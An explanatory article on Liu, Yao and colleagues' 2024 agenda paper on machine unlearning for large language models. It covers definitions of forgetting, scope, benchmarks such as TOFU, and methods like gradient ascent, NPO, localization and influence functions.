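# "Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models": the 2024 agenda paper by Sijia Liu, Yuanshun Yao and coauthors

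## What is the paper, and what problem does it address?

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Sijia Liu, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues, is a survey and research agenda on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or abilities no longer affect what it does. It focuses on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some of that text is private, copyrighted or dangerous, and developers may discover this only after training. The authors posted the paper in February 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it a year later.

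### How a model stores what it learns

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training repeatedly feeds the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. If many passages name Paris as the capital of France, these adjustments add up, and the model learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Training usually leaves this fact spread across many weights, which also help with grammar, other capitals and much else.

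A language model also has limited room to store its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. Memorization rose with the amount of data and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A research summary in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a likely range of 2 to 4 bits. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure holds for larger ones, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. A trillion tokens of training text take up roughly a thousand times as much, so the model cannot keep most of its training text as separate items. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, their models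 memorized until they reached capacity, then began to generalize and retained less of individual items. A given document may survive as a few memorized phrases and a slight influence on the rest of what the model learned.

Information is harder to delete from a model than from a database. A database administrator can delete a customer's row, confirm that it is gone, and leave the other rows unchanged. A model has no separate row to delete, and changing the weights that produce one answer tends to disturb other answers too. Asking the model about the deleted item and getting no answer is weak evidence that it is gone, because a model that fails on one wording of a question may succeed on another. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction to the field from Stanford, Ken Liu (2024) compared training data to food. If Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake, he can pay her for it or buy her another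 one, but he can't return it.

### From search links to trained models

The demand for forgetting began in law in 2014, when the European Union's highest court ruled that people have a right to control what appears when someone searches for their names. This "right to be forgotten" was followed by a right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Search engines could comply because a search index works much like a database. Google had removed more than 170,000 links by October 2014 and had received over 250,000 requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*.

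Deleting a record doesn't remove what a system has already computed from it. In 2015, Cao and Yang addressed this problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which gave machine unlearning its name. A member of their lab had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after deleting the search from his history. Cao and Yang were concerned with security as well as privacy. An attacker can stop a malware detector from recognizing malware by adding doctored examples to its training data, and the detector's owner then needs it to forget those examples quickly.

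Cao and Yang's solution works for learning methods that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, uses counts of how many spam messages and how many ordinary messages contained each word, such as "lottery". If each total has the form G = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), then forgetting the message xₚ means replacing G with G − g(xₚ) and recomputing the filter. This gives the same filter as retraining without xₚ. Cao and Yang tried this on Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining it to remove one polluted sample took over a day, while subtraction took less than a second.

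The trick does not work for language models, because each update to the weights depends on all the earlier updates. Removing one document from early in training would have changed every later step slightly, so there is no fixed amount to subtract.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The remaining option is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, which researchers call exact unlearning and treat as the gold standard. If D is the full training set, F the data to forget, and A the training procedure, the developer has A(D) and wants A(D∖F), the model the same procedure would have produced without F. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, because the initial weights are random and the data is usually shuffled. A model therefore meets the definition if it could just as well have come from retraining, even if its weights don't match those of a particular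 retrained model.

For a large model this is very expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for the most advanced models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That growth is closer to a doubling each year, a bit slower than the earlier trend, but a run still costs far too much to repeat for one person's deletion request. The developer would also have to find everything that needs removing. Ken Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

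One way to reduce the computation needed for retraining, known as SISA, is to split the training data into N separate parts, train a model on each and combine their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one of the N models, which takes about 1/N of the computation. But SISA gives up much of what makes language models work, since their abilities improve when a single large model trains on all the data. Ken Liu also points out that companies retrain their models periodically anyway and could save up deletion requests for the next round. That seems reasonable for some privacy claims, if the delay is legal, but it is a poor solution for a model that is producing dangerous instructions today.

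Researchers are therefore interested in approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model so that it comes close to the retrained one, with less computation. Most methods use a forget set of examples that represent what the model should forget, and a retain set of examples on which it should behave as before. They then fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) to change its answers on the forget set while preserving its answers on the retain set.

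An unlearned model meant to be close to a retrained one can still differ from it widely. In a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, entrants had to make a small image-recognition network forget some of the faces it had trained on. The organizers compared 512 unlearned copies from each entrant with 512 networks retrained without those faces. By Ken Liu's account, true retraining scored about 0.19 on their measure of similarity, the winning entry about 0.12, and a crude method that runs training in reverse about 0.06. The organizers could retrain the network 512 times because it was small, but the developer of a large language model normally doesn't have even one retrained copy to compare against.

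### Why language models make it harder

Liu and colleagues identify that missing comparison as part of the problem, and they give four reasons why unlearning is harder in language models than in the classifiers that earlier researchers studied.

Unlearning targets are hard to locate. A request may concern a set of documents or an idea that appears in millions of them. A chatbot that recites details from Harry Potter may have learned them from the novels or from fans' online discussions, or it may be looking them up in a search engine as it answers. Deleting the novels from the training data would address only the first case. Researchers also had no standard collection of texts to work on, so each team defined its own task.

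The models are also huge, and many are closed. Outsiders can often query a commercial model but cannot access its weights, which rules out most unlearning methods. Retraining such large models without the data to be forgotten is impractical, so researchers need substitutes for the retrained model. One is TOFU, a test in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget them. Producing a version that never learned those facts takes little compute.

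The unlearning scope is the boundary between prompts whose answers should change and those whose answers should not. Most unlearning requests leave this boundary vague. Ken Liu, for example, asks whether a model that must forget Joe Biden must also forget the color of Biden's cat.

The fourth reason is weak evaluation. When Liu and colleagues were writing, other researchers had already recovered sensitive information from models after it had supposedly been deleted. Weak evaluation is arguably the most serious of the four problems. A developer can tolerate an unclear target or a high cost, but a test that passes a model which still holds the knowledge gives false assurance and makes it impossible to tell whether the other problems are improving.

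### What unlearning is for

Liu and colleagues see two areas of application. One is copyright and privacy, where the complaint is about the data itself. US regulators can order a company to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, which is called algorithmic disgorgement. In the best-known case, a weight-loss app from WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) used a model containing health information taken illegally from children. If the company could remove the effect of the illegal data, it might keep the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues also have in mind the lawsuits by writers and the *New York Times* against AI companies, and the risk that a model will repeat someone's personal details.

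The other area is harm reduction, which targets what the model can do, regardless of which data taught it. Here the authors list toxic and discriminatory output, false statements, and instructions for building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also argue that unlearning can be cheaper than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to correct a model's behavior, in which people judge the model's answers and further training favors the ones they prefer. That method needs examples of good answers, which developers often have to pay people to produce, while unlearning needs examples of bad answers, which users report for free and a company's own testers can find.

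The two areas call for different kinds of evidence. Someone with a legal right to deletion may want proof that it happened, which is hard to give because different datasets can produce the same model. Ken Liu gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that already lie exactly on it. Removing a point doesn't change the line, so no one can tell from the line whether that point was used. For harm reduction, Ken Liu thinks developers can be more lenient and settle for a model that is safe enough in practice. That is plausible for rude language but less so for weapons, where a single determined user may be enough to cause harm.

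Later surveys cover the same topics. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still starts from personal data, copyright and malicious use. *SoK*, by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), classifies methods by the intention behind the unlearning.

### Authors, versions and agenda

Sijia Liu, the first author, worked at Michigan State University and IBM Research, and Yuanshun Yao worked at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An early version lists thirteen authors, about half of them affiliated with IBM or ByteDance. The others came from Michigan State, MIT, Stanford and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Chris Yuhao Liu was added later, bringing the total to fourteen. Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford author, also coauthored a skeptical December 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, with Bogen, Cooper and colleagues.

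Liu and colleagues posted six versions between February 13 and December 6, 2024. The February version, which was presented as a position paper, does not mention WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, or negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of training in reverse. It also does not cover relearning attacks, in which a little further fine-tuning brings supposedly forgotten knowledge back. The December version covers all three and has a fuller list of research directions. Liu and colleagues had already warned before December that fine-tuning can bring unwanted behavior back, and had called for testing unlearned models after fine-tuning. Whether the paper can be credited with foreseeing a problem may therefore depend on the version.

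In its final form the agenda begins with three demands on any unlearning method:

- Generality: it should cope with different kinds of targets and datasets, and with closed models as well as open ones.
- Authenticity: it should really remove both the influence of the data and the associated abilities, and the removal should hold up under many kinds of tests, including deliberate attacks.
- Precision: it should define its scope exactly and leave the model's general performance outside that scope intact.

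Four directions for research follow:

- Sensitivity and scaling: how much the results of unlearning depend on the choices made in applying it, and how they change as models grow.
- Robustness and certification: unlearning that withstands attack, with some guarantee that it does.
- Benchmarks for precision: tests of whether unlearning stays within its intended scope.
- Interpretability: using the study of a model's inner workings to guide unlearning.

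The authors also want regulation of unlearning practice, including areas such as data retention, consent and the right to be forgotten, especially in sensitive fields like health care and security. Their last proposal is an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", a standard document in which a developer would record who took part in an unlearning exercise, which data it targeted, how it was done and how the model did on the tests afterward.

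## What does the paper mean by forgetting, and where does it draw the boundary?

Liu and colleagues define unlearning through a question. How can a developer efficiently and effectively remove the influence of specific "unlearning targets", along with the associated abilities, while preserving the model's performance on everything else? They break the question into four parts:

- Targets: what the model should forget. A target can be a set of data points, such as passages containing someone's address, or a broader concept, such as anything to do with Harry Potter.
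- Influence erasure: undoing what the target did to the model. This means studying both which data led to an unwanted output and which parts of the model produce it. The erasure should also hold when someone deliberately tries to extract the forgotten information.
- Effectiveness: answers should change on prompts inside the unlearning scope and stay the same on prompts outside it.
- Efficiency: the work should cost far less than retraining. It should also be feasible for developers who are short of memory, can't trace the relevant training data or can only send queries to the model.

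The definition covers both removing the influence of particular data and removing a capability, whatever its source. Liu and colleagues call these goals intertwined, but tie the first mainly to intellectual property and the second mainly to safety. When a model has learned the same knowledge from several sources, which is normal for anything well known, removing the influence of one source does not remove the capability.

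### Which prompts are in scope

Carmen Montenegro is a fictional historical novelist, one of 200 authors that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented with GPT-4 for the TOFU test, with 20 questions and answers about each. If a model has learned about Montenegro and must now forget her, a direct question about her genre is clearly in scope, and so is a paraphrase such as "What sort of novels is Carmen Montenegro known for?" A multi-step question is also in scope if the answer depends on her genre, for example whether her novels are more likely to take place in Tudor England or on Mars. Translations count too, and Liu and colleagues note that unlearning with English examples doesn't guarantee the same result in other languages.

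Questions about other authors are out of scope. Maini and colleagues test three groups of questions, each further from the target: other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. In one experiment they made Meta's Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the invented authors. Its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors worsened less, and those about the world hardly changed. Maini and colleagues attribute this to knowledge entanglement, meaning that a model stores related things in overlapping ways, so an edit aimed at one also damages the others.

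The boundary is easy to draw in TOFU because each author is a separate invented person. Liu and colleagues give the harder case of unlearning economics while retaining econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to test their theories against data. Econometricians have to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. It is hard to see how a model could explain that problem after forgetting what demand is. Someone has to decide whether the problem is in scope, because the developer can't determine this by inspecting the model.

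Even a single fact can have an unclear boundary, because facts imply other facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. *GONE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It takes facts from public databases such as Wikidata, uses direct, paraphrased and multi-step questions to test whether a model has forgotten each one, and checks that the model retains unrelated knowledge.

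Even when the boundary is clear, removing the knowledge inside it can damage the knowledge outside it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in how much the knowledge to forget overlaps with the knowledge to keep. Earlier studies could not isolate the effect of this overlap because they kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method. At the same level of forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge to keep as the most entangled one did, under two of the three methods tested. Under the third, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much as the least entangled. Some of the collateral damage therefore seems to depend on how the model learned, though the choice of unlearning method matters too.

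Entanglement also helps predict what unlearning will fail to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a statistical model used only a prompt's entanglement with the target to predict, before any unlearning, whether the answer would still be factual afterward. It scored up to 0.834, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the direction of the relationship reversed between unlearning methods, so a developer can't assume that closely entangled prompts are always the ones that still produce factual answers.

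### The objective as a formula

Liu and colleagues express the trade-off between forgetting and retaining as a quantity for the developer to minimize:

average over F of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) + λ × average over R of ℓ(y | x; θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights, which the developer adjusts.
- F is the forget set and R is the retain set.
- x is a prompt from one of these sets.
- y_f is the answer the developer wants after unlearning, and y is the normal answer to a prompt in the retain set.
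- ℓ is the prediction loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. A likely answer has a low loss.
- λ is a number, zero or higher, that sets how much the retain set counts. It is zero if there is no retain set.

The first average is the forget loss, and the second is the retain loss. The forget loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the replacement answer, so lower is better.

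Suppose an update to the weights lowers the forget loss by 2.0 and raises the retain loss by 0.5. This makes a typical replacement answer about 7.4 times as likely and a typical retained answer about 40% less likely. With λ = 1, the total loss changes by −2.0 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the developer accepts the update, but with λ = 5 it changes by −2.0 + 5 × 0.5 = +0.5, so the developer rejects it. The break-even point is λ = 4. Real training takes many small steps in whatever direction lowers the total, but λ still determines how much the retain loss can rise for a given drop in the forget loss.

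The formula covers only the prompts in the forget and retain sets. If the retain set contains general trivia but no econometrics, the model could get much worse at econometrics without changing the total. λ controls how much damage the developer will tolerate, but the formula measures that damage only on the examples chosen for the retain set.

### What the model should say instead

The formula doesn't specify the replacement answer y_f. One option is to invent a substitute, as Eldan and Russinovich did at Microsoft in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They wanted Llama-2-7B to behave roughly as if it had never trained on the Harry Potter books. Running training in reverse on the books worked poorly. In one of their examples, Harry introduces himself with "My name is" and the next word is "Harry". Penalizing that word mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves.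 In another, penalizing "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend mostly promotes "Hermione".

Eldan and Russinovich needed to know, for each word in the Harry Potter books, what a model that had not been trained on them would have predicted. They used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 distinctive terms and suggest generic replacements, so that Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch became "Skyball". They gave the translated text to the original model and recorded its predictions. They also trained a second copy further on the books, then lowered the score of any word that this copy scored higher than the original did. They then fine-tuned the original model on the real text, using the resulting generic predictions as the correct answers. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for training the original model.

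The edited model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. Some information still leaked. For example, the model listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich expected that the model might also forget things it should have kept, such as the Wikipedia article about the books, and suggested teaching it these again afterward. They warn that the task may have been easier because the books have many distinctive names to swap, far more than a textbook has.

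Liu and colleagues object that invented substitutes blur the line between a legitimate answer and a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that language models often produce. The edited model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director", which a user who didn't know better might believe. The objection is fair for a product, but it is hard to reconcile with treating retraining as the gold standard, because a model that had never read the books might well make something up too.

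A second option is refusal. Maini and colleagues trained models to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer". This avoids misleading the user, but Liu and colleagues warn that the model can also start refusing questions outside the unlearning scope, making a chatbot frustrating to use. A refusal is also weak evidence that the information is gone, since the model may still hold it.

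The developer can also leave the replacement answer unspecified. Gradient ascent and related methods push the model away from its old answer without controlling what it says instead. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the unlearned model gives a fictitious author's name as "John Smith" and then adds the meaningless fragment "sierpni". In another, it continues a news story with a row of commas, which a copyright holder might accept but few users would.

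### Examples the model never saw

The forget set doesn't have to come from the model's training data, which developers often don't have or can't search for the relevant parts. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama's training data, so they used the text of the Harry Potter books plus about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. A forget set can also consist of text extracted from the model itself, or of examples written to illustrate a concept. Liu and colleagues point out that the target is usually a general concept, so unlearning has to generalize from the examples to similar material anyway.

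This makes sense for removing a capability, but it no longer matches exact unlearning. If nothing in F was in the training data D, then D∖F is just D, and retraining without the forget set produces a model that still has all the unwanted knowledge.

### When a retrained model still knows the answer

The same difficulty arises when the forget set does come from the training data but other documents contain the same facts. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earthquake in Japan that both a newspaper report and Wikipedia describe. If the developer deletes the report and retrains the model, it should no longer reproduce the report's wording but should still answer questions about the earthquake.

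To test this, Jeung and colleagues wrote five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty appear in all five documents, and each document also includes 12 who appear in no other. A model that forgets one document should lose those 12 professors and keep the 60 shared ones. They tried nine unlearning methods. Most could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to erase the 12 professors without damaging knowledge of the shared 60.

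A model retrained without any exact copy of a passage can still reproduce it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Liu (not Sijia Liu), Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some of these passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1%.

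In cases like these, the two goals of the 2024 definition conflict. Matching a model retrained without the newspaper report means keeping the earthquake's magnitude, since Wikipedia supplies it too, but removing the associated capability means the model should no longer be able to state it. Hardly anyone would want that capability removed for an earthquake, but hardly anyone would settle for matching the retrained model if it could still give instructions to make a toxin.

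### Three attempts to fix the definition

Bogen and colleagues, including Koyejo, distinguish removal from suppression. Removal eliminates the effect of training data on the model, while suppression keeps content out of its outputs. Neither guarantees the other. A model can store a phone number that it never outputs, and a model that was never trained on the number can still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him, apparently because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

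They also show how hard it is to decide what to remove. Deleting every copyrighted image of Spiderman would still leave images of people wearing Spiderman costumes at Halloween, but deleting everything related to spiders, comic books, red and blue, or the human form would be absurd. They suspect that people who ask for unlearning often really want suppression, and they advise policymakers to expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. By their division, the formula above describes suppression, because both of its terms measure the model's answers rather than the model's distance from a retrained one.

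*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) still uses retraining as the reference but splits the problem according to what the developer leaves out. As before, A(D∖F) is the model retrained without the forget set F.

- Untraining: the edited model should be statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖F).
- Unlearning: F contains some examples of a behavior, and F* contains every example of that behavior in D. The edited model should be statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖F*).

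One common definition of "indistinguishable" compares the chance that the edited model falls in a given set of possible models with the chance that a retrained model does. For every such set, each chance must be at most e^ε times the other, plus a small δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither chance can be more than about 10% larger than the other.

They illustrate the distinction with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still classifies the circles correctly, because it learned from the many other circles in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because there were few other stars. After unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong. The distinction also mattered in earlier research on removing the effects of corrupted data, where methods designed for untraining failed badly if the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples.

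Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing distinction between "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" is unclear, because the terms could describe either what goes into the method or what comes out. Deleting a few data points might change nothing, or it might remove a whole concept. They favor shared definitions over having each paper state its own problem, because shared definitions would make results easier to compare. They also acknowledge that some general abilities, such as an image model's ability to detect edges, come from so many different examples that no natural F* exists. F* seems almost as hard to identify for something like dangerous chemistry, where ordinary textbooks contribute too.

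Yoon, Jun and No would reserve "machine unlearning" for exactly or approximately matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that untraining and want to use "unlearning" for something else. Yoon and colleagues would call most other work suppression, editing, refusal or something similar. They also emphasize derived capabilities, which a model gains from the data but can use well beyond it. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at math in general. Refusing to answer the original problems wouldn't undo that improvement, but retraining without the data would.

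They consider five objections:

- Removing unsafe behavior is a reasonable thing to call unlearning. They agree that the work is valuable, but say that its boundaries come from someone's policy and not from the data.
- It is enough for a model not to answer. They accept this when the only concern is what users see, but not when the developer promised to remove the data's influence.
- Nobody can retrain the largest models. They reply that a developer can use a stated substitute for the retrained model, or make a more modest claim.
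- A retrained model may hallucinate, or may still give the answer because other data supports it. They say that an unlearned model should then do the same, and that anyone who wants silence is asking for a policy.
- "Unlearning" could remain an umbrella term with qualifiers. They call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and standard of comparison.

The last option seems the most practical, since the broad use of the word is unlikely to go away. The strict definition is also less precise than it looks, because even a "precisely specified" forget set involves a judgment about near-duplicates. In Ken Liu's experiment, the share of passages that survived retraining was 40% or 1%, depending on what counted as a copy.

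Conflicting descriptions of the Harry Potter study show how much confusion there is about what forgetting means. Eldan and Russinovich set out to reproduce the effect of retraining the model without the books, but Liu and colleagues describe the target as Harry Potter content from any source, including blog posts and news articles. Triantafillou and colleagues list the study under untraining, while Yoon and colleagues list it under knowledge editing.

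Liu and colleagues already conceded several of these points in the 2024 paper. They acknowledged that their formula might not be the only or best one, that the scope of some targets is hard to determine, and that copyright and safety call for different emphases. But they kept retraining as the gold standard for unlearning in general, and they gave no rule for cases where the retrained model still has the knowledge the developer wants removed.

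## Which methods does the paper survey, and how would it test them?

Liu and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that change the model's weights and those that change only its input. Most research has gone into changing the weights, usually by some variant of gradient ascent.

### Gradient ascent and why it collapses

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Gradient ascent uses the same calculation on the forget set but moves the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers that probability.

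Gradient ascent doesn't stop on its own. In a simple classifier, each training step pushes on an answer's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Ordinary training raises p, so the push weakens as the model learns, from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the push grows toward 1 and stays there, and the weights keep changing even after the model has stopped giving the answer.

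Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Its resemblance to a retrained model improved briefly, then got worse. With 1% of the authors, the resemblance peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent point at which to stop.

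### Negative preference optimization

Their alternative, NPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the ones to forget. It minimizes

L = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer y to prompt x.
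- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave to it.
- β is a positive number that sets how quickly the push fades.

This loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent's loss has no floor. If r is the current probability divided by the original one, each NPO step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1, so w = 1 and the two methods make equally large updates. Once the unwanted answer is a hundred times less likely, r = 0.01, and with β = 1, w is 0.02 / 1.01, or about 0.02.

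| Probability of the unwanted answer, relative to the start | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One half | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while NPO moves them a distance that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

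On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that could make the model convincingly forget 10% of the authors while largely preserving its other abilities. Increasing the retain term's weight also improved forgetting at first, which surprised the researchers. They suspect the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts. After tuning the weight, they could make the model forget up to 90% of the authors.

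*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO, the gentler method, removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. NPO's success may also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B. In *TULIP* (2026), Kim, Shen and colleagues ran NPO on three newer Llama models, and it failed the 10% task on all of them.

### Training on relabeled answers

Developers can also avoid gradient ascent by giving the forget set new answers and training the model normally on those. The generic Harry Potter text and the "I do not know" replies described earlier both work this way. The training updates shrink as the model learns the new answers, so this kind of collapse is less of a risk. But the new behavior can spread. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" also said it in reply to common-sense questions.

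A related method trains a small set of add-on weights to produce the unwanted material, such as toxic text, and then subtracts those weights from the model.

### Finding the right weights first

All of these methods can alter weights that have nothing to do with the target. Localization tries to find the relevant weights first. Causal tracing, for example, garbles the subject of a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the model's internal state one layer at a time to see which layer recovers the right answer. Other methods look for the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set, or for individual neurons that respond to it.

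Liu and colleagues consider localization promising. They expect it to make unlearning more efficient, reduce collateral damage and show where in the model the change happened. It could also make adversarial training more efficient, in which a developer attacks the model during unlearning to make the result more robust.

Liu and colleagues recommend localization without discussing evidence against a key assumption behind it, which their coauthor Peter Hase had already published. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, then tried editing the fact at various layers. Edits often worked well in layers that tracing had not singled out, and the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer.

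Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors and another, the oracle, on all except those to be forgotten. They then ran the oracle on questions about the omitted authors and replaced its internal state at a single layer with the other copy's. The oracle's accuracy at predicting the next token of the answer rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The transplanted state must therefore have already contained the answer, which the remaining layers only had to decode. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between prompts.

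TULIP, an unlearning method, estimates that layer separately for each prompt and removes the part of the internal state that points to the answer. On the 5% TOFU task, it scored 0.89 for similarity to the oracle, compared with 0.24 for NPO. It also did better than the same method applied at the best single layer. Choosing a layer for each prompt also improved NPO.

This suggests that localization can help if it identifies where a particular answer forms, even though causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. The evidence is limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters. The removal also held up poorly when Kim and colleagues stored the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, with TULIP's score falling to 0.30.

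### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how the weights would have turned out without a given training example. For a model trained on n examples, the estimate for removing example z is

θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the Hessian H describes the curvature of the average loss with respect to the weights.

Suppose a "model" is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 4. To forget the 10, the formula uses a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6 and a Hessian of 1, which gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would give 2, so the estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. A second correction, computed on the remaining data, would reach 2 exactly.

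Researchers rarely use this method on language models. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, so they have to approximate it, and the approximations add error. Liu and colleagues still think the method is underrated. They point to work that repeats the correction many times during training instead of making one large correction. They also suggest applying it only to the weights that localization picks out, though the doubts about localization apply here too.

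### Leaving the weights alone

Input-based methods put instructions or examples in the prompt, or use a filter to catch questions about the target. One method, ECO, detects such questions and adds noise to the model's numerical representation of them, so that the model can't identify whom the question is about. These methods need little compute, and some work on closed models.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such guardrails can match fine-tuning on standard tests, but argue that they may not produce a genuinely unlearned model. They compare the guardrails to earlier defenses against adversarial attacks, which looked strong until attackers bypassed them. The objection is decisive if the weights are public, since anyone can run the model without the filter. It matters less for a company that keeps the weights private and only needs to control what users see.

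### How unlearning differs from model editing

Model editing changes a specific piece of a model's behavior, such as an outdated fact. It resembles unlearning in that both need a clear scope and both can start by locating the relevant weights. Liu and colleagues see three differences:

- An editor knows what the new answer should be. In unlearning, the right answer is sometimes unknown.
- Editing creates a new link between a question and an answer. Unlearning is supposed to eliminate the influence of the old knowledge.
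- Some editing methods store corrections outside the weights and supply them when needed. Liu and colleagues think unlearning calls for deeper changes to the model itself.

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add the practical rule that an edit counts as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains of the old association.

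### Comparing with a retrained model

Liu and colleagues' first proposed test is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. TOFU is useful for this comparison because its authors are invented, so a model learns about them only through fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre and other details for each author. In an early attempt without these details, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 for overlap with the correct answers before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterward.

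The knowledge comes only from this fine-tuning, so retraining means fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the data without the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten. This takes at most 4,000 short question-and-answer pairs, instead of trillions of tokens.

The comparison then takes three steps:

1. For each question about a forgotten author, compute the truth ratio: the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. If "Romance" and the other wrong genres average 0.15 for Carmen Montenegro and "Historical Fiction" gets 0.60, the ratio is 0.25.
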